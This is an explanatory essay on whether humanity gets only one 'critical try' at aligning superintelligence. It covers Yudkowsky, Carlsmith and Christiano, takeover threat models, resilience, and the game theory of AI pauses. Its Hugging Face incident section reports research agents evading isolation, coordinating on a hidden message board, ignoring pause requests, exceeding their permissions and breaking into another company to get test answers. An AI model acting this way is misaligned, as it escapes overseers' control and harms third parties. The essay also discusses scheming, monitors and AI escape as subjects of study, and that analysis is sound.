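Those who fear advanced AI argue that its worst failure would leave nobody able to fix the rules afterwards. People have made aircraft, medicines and banks safer largely by changing rules that had failed. Weapons inspectors, too, have often learned from being deceived. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while international inspectors visited its declared sites. After the programme was discovered, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up a stronger agreement that gave inspectors wider access.

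### From trial and error to the critical try

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. An existential risk affects everybody and allows no recovery. It would either destroy the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could become. Bostrom pointed out that people learned to deal with dangerous animals, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, because these had happened many times. With an existential risk "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people would have to foresee the danger and make sacrifices to prevent it before it had happened even once.

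In a footnote, he allowed an exception for meteors, because small ones hit the Earth and help scientists estimate how likely a huge one is. But he thought most of the serious existential risks had no such milder version. Much of the later argument about AI is over whether today's misbehaving models are a milder version of this kind.

In "AGI Ruin", a 2022 list of dangers, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against building superintelligence largely because researchers could not rely on trial and error. He wrote that they must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He did not call this impossible, and he thought human science could solve every problem on his list given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

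He illustrates how science normally goes with a small component of neural networks. For decades most researchers used a mathematical function called the sigmoid, until they found that a much simpler one worked better. He suspects that alignment also has simple solutions, which people would find eventually, but that they will make the critical try before then, using the equivalent of sigmoids.

A critical try is an attempt that could fail badly enough to prevent any further attempt. Lesser failures may be recoverable, since even a badly run space mission has some faults that engineers can fix. In 2026, Yudkowsky complained that people kept misunderstanding the idea and suggested renaming it the Irretrievability Problem.

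A critical try can go wrong slowly. Germany took six weeks to defeat France in 1940, which was still too fast for France to rebuild its defences. A critical try can also come late in a series, as at Chernobyl, where the reactor had run for about two years before it exploded. Most first tries aren't critical, because the engineer can try again after a failure, such as a toaster that catches fire.

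People can also learn from rehearsals before a critical try. The first astronauts to land on the Moon, in July 1969, had one chance to get it right, but two months earlier NASA had sent another crew to within about 15 kilometres of the surface to rehearse nearly everything except the landing. In a 2024 essay on first critical tries, Joe Carlsmith cites the Moon landing as something complicated that people got right the first time by practising in conditions that were safer but similar enough.

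People can face a deadline and still have more than one try. If astronomers see an asteroid coming ten years ahead, there may be time to send a spacecraft and, if it misses, send another. A mission has to succeed only when there is no time left for a second one.

Whether a try is critical depends on whose try it is. A start-up can redesign its running shoe many times but may have enough money for only one launch. That launch is critical for the start-up, but other companies will still make shoes if it fails. An attempt to build superintelligence would be critical for everybody if its failure killed everybody or kept them from ever building another.

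### A lander, a probe and a line of forts

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay describes three historical failures. The first is the loss of NASA's Viking 1 lander, which reached Mars in 1976. No technician could visit it, so its engineers built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

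NASA could repair many of the lander's faults by radio, but only while the radio link worked. AI developers can similarly retrain a model, monitor it or switch it off. A model that hid from its monitors or resisted retraining would damage their means of repairing it. But the lander is also evidence that remote repair can work well, since it lasted more than six years when NASA had planned for 90 days.

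The Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, stopped transmitting in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators could not be certain why, but they thought it most likely that propellant had leaked past some valves during the eleven-month flight and burst the pipes when the probe prepared to fire its engine. NASA could put equipment in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but it could not reproduce eleven months of weightless flight. The investigators also criticised NASA's reliance on equipment that had a good record on Earth-orbiting satellites, which do a different job.

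This is probably the closest of the three cases to AI, because the tests were careful and still differed from the real conditions in a way that mattered. Yudkowsky adds that NASA knew the relevant physics almost perfectly, whereas nobody understands what goes on inside an AI model nearly as well. But the failure ended only that mission. Three years later, NASA launched the Mars Global Surveyor with copies of most of the lost instruments, and it worked.

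The third case is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began to build in 1929 with the lessons of the First World War in mind. In May 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that the main forts did not cover. French commanders had counted on the forest to delay an attack until they could bring up more troops, and had disregarded a war game that suggested otherwise. They learned that they were wrong only after they had lost the war.

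Some readers objected that the forts did their job. France had meant them to push a German attack north into Belgium, where its best troops would be waiting, and those troops were in Belgium when the Germans cut through behind them. But that means the mistake was in the plan rather than the forts, so Yudkowsky's point still holds. A better objection is that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. Having one try does not by itself make failure likely, and in a war an army only has to make fewer fatal mistakes than its enemy.

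If an AI took over the whole world, no undefeated allies would be left to learn from the loss and fight on. France was liberated in 1944 largely because it had allies who had not been defeated with it and who did both.

Yudkowsky concludes from these cases that good engineers know which projects to refuse. An aerospace engineer starts with a design that well-understood physics implies should work, and spends years making sure it does. If somebody asked the same engineer for a contagious virus that reversed ageing, the engineer would decline, because no theory yet describes what such a virus would look like. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence is like the virus in this respect. On this view, more careful testing would not be enough, because developers lack the understanding that makes such testing worthwhile.

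### How dangerous a critical try is

Carlsmith's essay separates the claim that people get only one try from the claim that they will probably fail it. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water relies on it containing no deadly poison, and would not live to learn from the mistake. Every sip is a critical try in that sense, but nobody minds because poisoned bottles are so rare. Having only one try at alignment is therefore frightening only if there is also some reason to think it might well fail.

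Skill may not make any difference either. Carlsmith imagines scientists running a small experiment beside a supervolcano, which they think has a 10 percent chance of erupting as a result. If no experiment of that size could set off an eruption, even unskilled scientists would be safe. Similarly, researchers worry about scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned in order to gain power later. If present training methods don't produce scheming, developers could survive the first critical try without having solved anything, though they would still have been reckless to go ahead without knowing.

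The first atomic test, in July 1945, was a critical try of this kind, and Bostrom counts it as the first existential risk that humans created. Some physicists had feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and we now know that it could not have. In 1954, physicists at the laboratory that had designed the 1945 bomb expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons. It released 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients. The calculations were right for the critical try, but the 1954 error is a reason not to feel too comfortable about having relied on them.

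### When AI could win

For AI, Carlsmith ties the critical try to the first time that AI itself has a decisive strategic advantage, and so could take over if it tried. Before that point, a misaligned AI can do harm but cannot win. Afterwards, people are safe only if it chooses not to try. He distinguishes four forms of this advantage:

| Form of advantage | What it means | Could people avoid it? |
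|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Perhaps, by keeping the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over by working together, and they are able to do so | This is harder, but people could rely less on AIs as guards or keep them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose control if many AIs sought power at around the same time, even without a common plan | This is harder still, because isolating the AIs from one another is not enough |
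| Long-term correlation | The same would happen if they did so over a long period | This is easier than the short-term form, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks people should aim to prevent any single AI from gaining a unilateral advantage. But the obvious defences use more AI. A company might need a superintelligent guard to keep out a superintelligent hacker, and an army with AI weapons might need AI defences against someone else's AI weapons. Together, these defensive AIs could have the power that no single AI has. They could also fail at the same time without communicating, because a war or natural disaster could give many misaligned AIs an opportunity at once.

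Some people propose having several superintelligences keep one another in check. Yudkowsky replies that humanity would still get only one try at the whole arrangement, and he expects the superintelligences to make a deal with one another that excludes people. Carlsmith is less sure, because the AIs might be unable to communicate privately or might want different things. A group can also take over deliberately only if all of its members choose to join in.

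A takeover attempt might be a critical try for the AI as well, because people would probably shut the AI down if it failed. An AI that expected a stronger model to replace it soon might still make an attempt with a 10 percent chance of success, and defeating it would give people a very useful warning. But defeating one AI would not stop the next one from trying, so people would have to succeed every time.

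People may not know when the critical try takes place. An AI's chance of successfully taking control from humans could rise a little with each new model, from negligible to considerable, and developers might pass the point of danger while still arguing about how to measure it.

### One critical try after another

Developers who survived the first critical try would presumably go on to build stronger AI. If ten critical tries follow one another and each has an independent 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is

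0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If each of ten tries has a 99 percent chance of survival, the chance of surviving all ten is about 90 percent. If the tries never end, any constant risk makes disaster almost certain eventually, so the risk has to keep falling, and fall quickly. For example, if the first try has a 5 percent risk and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving them all is about 90 percent, however many there are.

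The tries may not be independent. Suppose the 5 percent is the chance that developers are using a flawed method, and that a flawed method would fail on the first try. Then anyone who survives the first try will survive the other nine, and the chance of surviving all ten stays at 95 percent. An aligned superintelligence might also make its successors much easier to align, as many optimists hope, which would make it even more important to get the first one right.

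### How much carries over from weaker AI

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" in 2022. He complained that Yudkowsky often treated the claim that people must get the first critical try right as if it meant they can't learn anything about alignment beforehand. Christiano expected to learn a lot from experiments and to improve alignment through ordinary research and development. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, thought the phrase "first critical try" understated the value of non-critical tries. He also hoped that AI systems would start to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give researchers some chances to practise.

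Yudkowsky replies that he never denied any of this. France learned from the First World War, and NASA learned from earlier probes. He asks whether people will have learned enough. Some arithmetic helps to show why both sides can be right about what they actually claim. Suppose a method of alignment starts out with several flaws, any one of which would be fatal in an AI that could win. Experiments on weaker AI give researchers a certain chance of finding and fixing each flaw. The table gives the chance that no fatal flaw is left when the critical try comes:

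| Fatal flaws at the start | 50% chance of fixing each | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 3% | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 12% | 82% |

Researchers who fix 90 percent of the flaws have learned an enormous amount from trial and error, as Christiano expected. Yet if there were five flaws, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being fixed, and any remaining flaw caused disaster, the chance of disaster would still be 41 percent. These numbers are invented, and some flaws would surely be survivable. But nobody knows how many flaws there are or what share of them weaker systems reveal, so people can agree about the value of experiments and still disagree wildly about the danger.

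Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect the share to be low. Lending a customer ten dollars won't show a bank whether they would steal a billion, even if their character never changes, because a clever thief would repay the ten dollars. He and Nate Soares make the same point about a colleague called Bob, who is appointed mock dictator of a small town to test whether he would make a good dictator of the country. Bob has a reason to behave well because he knows that the townspeople are watching and could throw him out. An AI that can't win against humanity also has a reason to behave well, whatever it wants, but that reason disappears once it can win.

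An alignment researcher argued in an online debate that many generations of AI models would come before any that could take over the world. These models would do the work of an intern, then of a manager, and then perhaps something like running a town. To give no warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher instead expected failures of growing size along the way, so if it all ended badly, people would have missed many chances to prevent it.

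This seems right about the failures, but it is only partly reassuring, because people might not learn from them. Another participant described how a company could notice that its model misbehaves, invest too little in finding out why, and then need the model too badly to wait. The company would apply a remedy that makes the misbehaviour rarer and harder to detect, and build a stronger model. The number of measured failures would fall throughout, and everyone would report progress.

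A direct way of reading an AI's intentions would help most, since it could reveal a plan to betray people before the AI could carry it out. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome such a method, but they warn that researchers could only have tested it on weaker minds, which may change a great deal on the way to superintelligence. A sceptic in the same debate replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, because new conditions matter only if they differ in a way that affects the machine.

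Perhaps the answer depends on the kind of failure. A model that cheats carelessly on today's tests will probably keep showing signs of it as it improves, and lessons about careless cheating should carry over fairly well. But studying models that can't deceive anybody is much less useful for understanding models that can. Marks's hope that models will deceive clumsily before they deceive skillfully is therefore among the more important predictions in the dispute.

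### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This was a large but survivable failure, the kind Christiano and Marks wanted people to learn from.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May, when the company was training research models it did not plan to release. In many of the exercises, the agents were supposed to work alone, without the internet. One agent left a note asking whether others had seen a missing file. More notes followed and became an improvised message board, where the agents also told one another how to reach the internet.

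An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Security staff rebuilt the service, and the rebuild happened to wipe the message board. The people leading that work did not know about the board or understand what it meant. OpenAI went back to testing its models, and by July 8 the agents had built a new board.

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability under weaker safeguards than OpenAI's customers get. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks they discussed on the board. They looked for solutions elsewhere and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved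 at about 1,200. Many already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the grader required more, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

Some agents refused to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical". Another paused because it doubted it had permission, but carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO". Hugging Face made the break-in public on July 16. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day.

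OpenAI called this a "warning shot". It already had software that reads the reasoning its models write as they work, but had not been running it on these tests. The company calculates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It now requires such monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible, and in late August its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold.

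This fits what Christiano and Marks predicted. The agents misbehaved before they could do irreparable damage, they left a written record of their reasons, and the company changed its methods.

The delay supports the other side. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company missed several signs, or saw them and failed to act. People can learn from a survivable failure only if they recognise it as a failure, which in this case took about two months and a break-in at another company. The calculation about monitoring may also make the monitors look better than they are, since OpenAI improved them after studying this same incident. A future model that knew about the monitors might not write down its plans so openly, and OpenAI itself expects that future incidents may look different.

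The agents were trying to get answers to a test, and there is no sign that they were trying to take over anything. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what an AI would do if it could win. It is more informative about Carlsmith's coordination advantage. OpenAI had tried to keep these agents apart, but they found a way to work together, then found another after the first one disappeared. This suggests that cutting AIs' lines of communication may not stop them from coordinating. More encouragingly, the agents coordinated badly. They got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

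Carlsmith had also warned that developers can make a critical try without trusting an AI's motives at all. They do this when they rely on the claim that a model can't escape, and a disaster would follow if it could. OpenAI had tested the barriers around its agents, but the agents got past them through flaws that nobody had known about. This did not lead to disaster in July 2026 because these agents could not do anything worse.

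Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thought the incident proved that no company could solve AI safety by working in secret, and he wanted every defender to have broad access to AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it isn't. The outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, can't fully determine how well OpenAI learns. OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which leaves out the weeks when its staff saw the early signs.

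### Limiting power and surviving failures

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that humanity has only one try. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but argue that capability becomes dangerous only when it brings power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They think people can keep capable AI from gaining that power. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough AI will gain power whatever anyone does, so they rely on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in alignment and would work on limiting AI's power instead.

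Narayanan and Kapoor's methods come from ordinary engineering. A company can give a program access only to what its job requires, install circuit breakers that stop it automatically, and make its important actions reversible. Auditors can check a system before and during use. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. If so, people would have time to adjust these controls as the systems changed.

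The Hugging Face incident gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses with its customers' version of ChatGPT could make the agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in such tests, but the company had not switched these safeguards on. However, the agents did break through the limits on their access. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect much of the pressure to control AI to come from the market, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. That pressure is weak inside a laboratory, where a developer tests models it has no plans to sell.

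Their prediction of gradual change has partly held up, since people still take part in AI research at Anthropic. But Claude's share of that work grew so fast in 2026 that even gradual change may be too quick for a legislature to keep up with.

By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress will. They favour many defences against its risks, of which alignment is only one, and say that resilience, the most neglected, "must become central". Resilience is a society's ability to withstand a failure and recover from it. For example, hospitals have some resilience if they can work without their computers, and software companies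 do if they can repair a flaw within hours.

If society is resilient enough to recover from a serious AI accident, it can try again. Suppose such an accident has a 20 percent chance of happening, and society could recover from nine out of ten. The chance of an accident it could not recover from is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent. If society could not recover from any of them, accidents would have to be ten times rarer to bring the risk that low. Unlike a halt, resilience doesn't require every developer's consent. Good backup power makes a town safer no matter which company's AI agents attack the grid or whether anyone intended the attack.

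Resilience helps least in the case that worries Yudkowsky most. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage could, by definition, overcome any defences people had left, so the chance of recovery would be close to zero. Resilience might keep AI from gaining that advantage if defences improved as fast as AI did. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. In their first tests, though, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. The researchers also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They plan to repeat the tests regularly, which is sensible given how fast AI is changing. If the gap closes, the case for relying on resilience will be much weaker.

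### Losing control by degrees

One can also doubt that there will be a decisive moment without being more optimistic about the outcome. In 2002, Bostrom included "whimpers" among the existential risks. These are scenarios in which an advanced civilisation drifts, gradually but irrevocably, towards a state with almost nothing left of what people value.

In 2019 Christiano, who later objected to Yudkowsky's way of talking about critical tries, described how people might hand more and more work to automated systems until they could no longer recover if many of the systems failed together. He expected such a collapse to come during a time of strain, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, but people would have lost the ability to recover some time before that, probably without noticing.

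Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI did all the work and paid for the state, this need would shrink, and people's influence might shrink with it, even if no AI seized power or disobeyed its owner.

An electricity company that lets AI run its grid can reverse that decision while the engineers who used to run the grid still work there. Thirty years later, those engineers have retired and the grid has become too complicated for anyone to run by hand, so the company could switch the AI off only by accepting long blackouts. Nobody could identify the year in which the company lost the ability to go back.

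The idea of a try doesn't fit this kind of failure well, because nobody launches anything and waits to see what happens. People would get hundreds of chances to change course, far more than in a sudden takeover, which is why Carlsmith thinks the long-term form of correlated failure is easier to prevent than the short-term one. But they might not use any of those chances, because each step would look sensible to whoever took it, and a company or country that held back would fall behind. For anyone who expects to lose control in this way, any particular launch is less of a worry, and it becomes more important to keep the skills, staff and legal powers needed to take control back.

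## Cooperation when there may be no next round

Rivals who don't trust each other often cooperate anyway, because they expect to meet again. A country that breaks a fishing quota this year may find its neighbours ignoring theirs next year. The two AI developers in the earlier example had no such reason to cooperate, since they chose only once whether to rush or wait. If they had to choose repeatedly, they might keep an agreement to wait even though each could gain by breaking it today. This works only if a developer that cheats still has to face the others afterwards, and one that gained superintelligence by cheating might not have to.

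### The threat of retaliation

Game theorists describe a round of the prisoner's dilemma with four payoffs. T, the temptation, is what a player gets by defecting while the other cooperates. R is the reward each gets if both cooperate, P is the punishment each gets if both defect, and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating while the other defects. In the two-rival example, at a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, T is 80, R is 50.6, P is 48 and S is 16.

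The harshest way to retaliate is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. Suppose both players do this, and each gives the next round a weight δ, between 0 and 1, compared with the present one. Cooperating forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

For the two rivals this is 29.4 / 32, or about 0.92. The weight reflects both patience and the chance of another round. Perfectly patient rivals would need at least a 92 percent chance of another round after each round, which means an average of about twelve rounds. The requirement is so strict because a rival who cheats gains 29.4 at once and then loses only 2.6 a round.

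People in laboratory experiments respond to this condition, though not as reliably as the theory suggests. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers covering 2,415 people. In most of the games, players knew the chance of another round but not when the game would end. By their seventh game, 49 percent of players cooperated in the first round when the payoffs met the condition, compared with 14 percent when the payoffs did not.

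Many players held back even when the condition was met, perhaps because it leaves out S, the cost of trusting the wrong person. A stricter test asks whether a player should cooperate when the other is equally likely to be a retaliator or someone who always defects. It requires

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S) / (T − S)

which is about 0.96 for the two rivals, or an average of roughly 25 rounds. In the pooled experiments, 56 percent of players cooperated when the payoffs passed this test.

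People also responded much more to the chance of another round once they had practice. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising that chance from about 10 to 90 percent increased cooperation by 14 percentage points in people's first game and by 61 points in their fifteenth. Governments have had some practice at cooperating on trade and arms control, but none at halting AI development.

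### When cheating might end the game

A developer that breaks a pause might win outright before anyone can retaliate. Suppose cheating has a chance w of settling the contest for good, so that the cheat gets 80 in every later round, and otherwise leads to the usual punishment. The rivals then keep the agreement only if

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ(wT + (1 − w)P)

With a weight of 0.95, a 4 percent chance of outright victory is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Even perfectly patient rivals would cheat if that chance were above about 8 percent.

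The 0.92 figure assumed, unrealistically, that the rounds continue after a catastrophe. If a catastrophe ends them, nobody is left to punish the cheat, but the cheat also loses all the later rounds. Including that loss lowers the weight needed for cooperation to about 0.70. The risk of ending everything can therefore help to hold an agreement together, provided the parties believe the risk is real. A developer who is confident that its own AI is safe will consider only what it could gain.

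Retaliation is also dangerous, because punishing a rival for rushing means rushing too. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, the leader sometimes preferred to keep waiting, so the follower had no retaliation to fear.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, compares AI with overfishing. Overfishing eventually empties the sea, which makes cheating less profitable, and everyone can see the damage. Fishing countries also meet every year and can punish one another. According to the post, none of this holds for AI. AI doesn't wear out with use, a leader may pull further ahead, and outsiders can't easily see what is going wrong inside a laboratory.

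The post also raises a good objection to its own argument: the prize may not be real. If racing makes a developer likely to lose control of what it builds, rushing alone is worth far less than 80, and the game becomes more like a stag hunt. A winner could also lose its lead if someone stole its model's weights. But as the post points out, the rivals act on what they believe about the prize, right or wrong.

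Like fishing, AI development has had many rounds so far, as companies released one model after another and competitors caught up within months. A company that broke a short pause in 2026 would probably have faced the same competitors again the next year. But cooperation could break down as soon as somebody suspects that the next round will be the last.

### Shorter rounds and smaller steps

In practice, a round lasts until the others discover the cheating and respond. Suppose a government cares 80 percent as much about next year as about this year. If it could cheat for a year before anyone noticed, it would give the next round a weight of 0.8, and the two rivals' agreement would fail. If inspectors caught the cheating after three months, the weight would be the fourth root of 0.8, or about 0.95, and the agreement could hold. Early detection also gives the cheater less time to win outright.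 For AI, detection would have to come very early, since Gan's follower could catch up in under six months once a pause had lasted two years.

Rivals can also divide one large promise into many small ones. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did, but neither wants to pay first. If they take turns giving small amounts, each can test the other's good faith cheaply, and neither ever gains much by stopping.

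The START I treaty of 1991 applied this idea to long-range nuclear weapons. It lowered the limits in three stages over seven years, with inspections throughout, so a side that caught the other cheating early would still have had most of its own weapons. AI developers could similarly agree to wait three months, check on one another and renew the agreement, instead of promising to wait eight years.

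Small steps have two weaknesses. If everyone knows which step is the last, nobody has a reason to keep the agreement at that step, because there is no later cooperation to lose. Expecting this, they have less reason to keep it at the step before, and so on back to the beginning. In experiments with a fixed number of rounds, cooperation typically collapses near the end, so a pause with an announced end date would be weakest just before that date. The other weakness is that some steps, such as switching on a superintelligence, can't be divided into smaller ones to see how a rival reacts.

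### Students facing a shared disaster

Psychologists and economists have studied how groups behave when they can avoid a disaster only together. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment in which groups of six students each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account, without talking to the others. If the account reached €120, they all kept whatever money they had left. Otherwise they could lose all of it, with a probability that varied between groups:

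| Chance of losing everything if the group failed | Groups that reached the target | Each student's expected money if all gave a fair share | If nobody gave anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

At a 10 percent risk, the groups that failed were acting reasonably, because giving nothing paid better on average. But at 90 percent, half the groups still failed, even though cooperating would have left everyone five times better off.

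The students in that experiment knew how much money they needed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how groups behave when they don't know how much is needed to avoid disaster. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but the pledges were not binding.

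When the students knew that they needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the disaster. In each of the other two, one person bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all 20 groups suffered the disaster. They proposed higher targets than the other groups, about 167 chips on average, but bought fewer than 80. Some groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and this made no significant difference.

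The reason is that an uncertain threshold makes each person's contribution seem less important. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and everyone else has bought 15, a student who buys 14 causes the disaster and loses €15 to save €1. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. The buyer pays €1 for the chip and gets back €0.15 from the lower risk, plus the €0.05 that every chip earns. The chip is worth €2 to the group, so the students again face a prisoner's dilemma.

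By the same arithmetic, buying the last chips stops being in a student's own interest once the range of possible thresholds is wider than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students:

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the disaster | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
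|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they appear to come from the same games, which means the two papers are not fully independent evidence. But the sharp change between the second and third rows is new, and it occurs where the theory predicts.

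The experiments are better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size. The same arithmetic applies to anyone who weighs what they would give up against a shared danger, but results from students playing for €15 don't show how often governments would cooperate. The results may underestimate cooperation between states, which can negotiate for years, inspect one another and impose sanctions. They may also overestimate it, because the students had equal stakes, saw what everyone had pledged and never doubted that the threshold existed. AI developers hide much of their work and disagree about whether there is a threshold, and some of them expect an enormous reward for going first.

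Climate talks offer a rough check outside the laboratory. In 2009 governments agreed that warming should stay below 2°C, then pledged cuts too small to keep it there. Barrett and Dannenberg think uncertainty about the threshold helps explain the shortfall, but the expense of cutting emissions could also explain much of it.

### Which system is the first dangerous one?

Nobody knows which AI system will be the first capable of taking over. If developers knew it would be the next one, even selfish rivals might hold back, just as the groups that needed exactly 150 chips usually cooperated. Without that knowledge, each new model looks like a small addition to a shared risk.

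Suppose two rivals know that the first dangerous model is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 20 generations. The next generation then carries a 5 percent risk, far below the 59 percent at which the rivals in the earlier example would start to prefer waiting together. If that generation is safe, the risk of the following one is 1 in 19, then 1 in 18, and so on. Rivals who applied the 59 percent rule to one generation at a time would be willing to build the first 19 and would refuse only the twentieth, so they would have a 95 percent chance of building the dangerous one. Rivals who looked further ahead would have a stronger reason to stop early, but only if each expected the other to look ahead too.

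The experiments suggest that knowing where the danger begins would do more for cooperation than knowing how bad the worst outcome would be, which people who argue about AI spend a lot of effort on. An agreed limit on the size of models would work differently from the 150-chip threshold in the experiments. A developer who crossed a limit set by negotiators would know that nothing would necessarily happen, so the others would still have to enforce it. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar conclusion for the climate and recommend trade restrictions like those that protected the ozone layer.

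### Warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable failure that shows a larger danger. It could partly make up for the lack of a second try by showing people roughly where the threshold lies or by frightening them into an agreement.

Disasters have often led to new rules. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government said nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. By the end of September, states had adopted two conventions. One requires governments to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and the other arranges emergency help. The International Atomic Energy Agency moved this fast partly because it had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects.

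The conventions dealt with the aftermath of accidents, and states did not adopt a binding treaty on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994. Soviet engineers had also known about a reactor flaw that contributed to the Chernobyl explosion, but they did not fix it in time. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which used the same type of reactor, showed that lowering the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power instead of reducing it.

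A warning can also come from someone else's disaster. Around 1960, the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The United States largely escaped because an official, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it. The scandal revived a stalled bill, and from 1962 companies had to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. In both cases, someone had already drafted much of the response.

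Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI will provide such a clear lesson. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website, they argue that a superintelligence would not act so clumsily that people had time to react. A survivable disaster would therefore come from a weaker AI, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. They also point out that Covid did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many experts thought a laboratory accident might have caused the pandemic.

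People may also get used to the warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares describe *The Lemoine Effect*, in which people dismiss each incident as not yet dangerous, and the next one is no longer news. People can also disagree about whether an incident is a warning shot or a minor bug. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

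*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post, lists what an effective warning would need. Among other things, it must come early enough, shock people, surprise them and clearly involve AI. It must also turn people against further AI development, which the post describes as especially unlikely. Generals who saw AI win a battle would probably want more of it, and a cyberattack on a power grid would increase demand for AI defences. Similarly, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the United States responded by joining a space race. The list is probably too demanding because, as the post acknowledges, several smaller events might together have an effect that no single one could.

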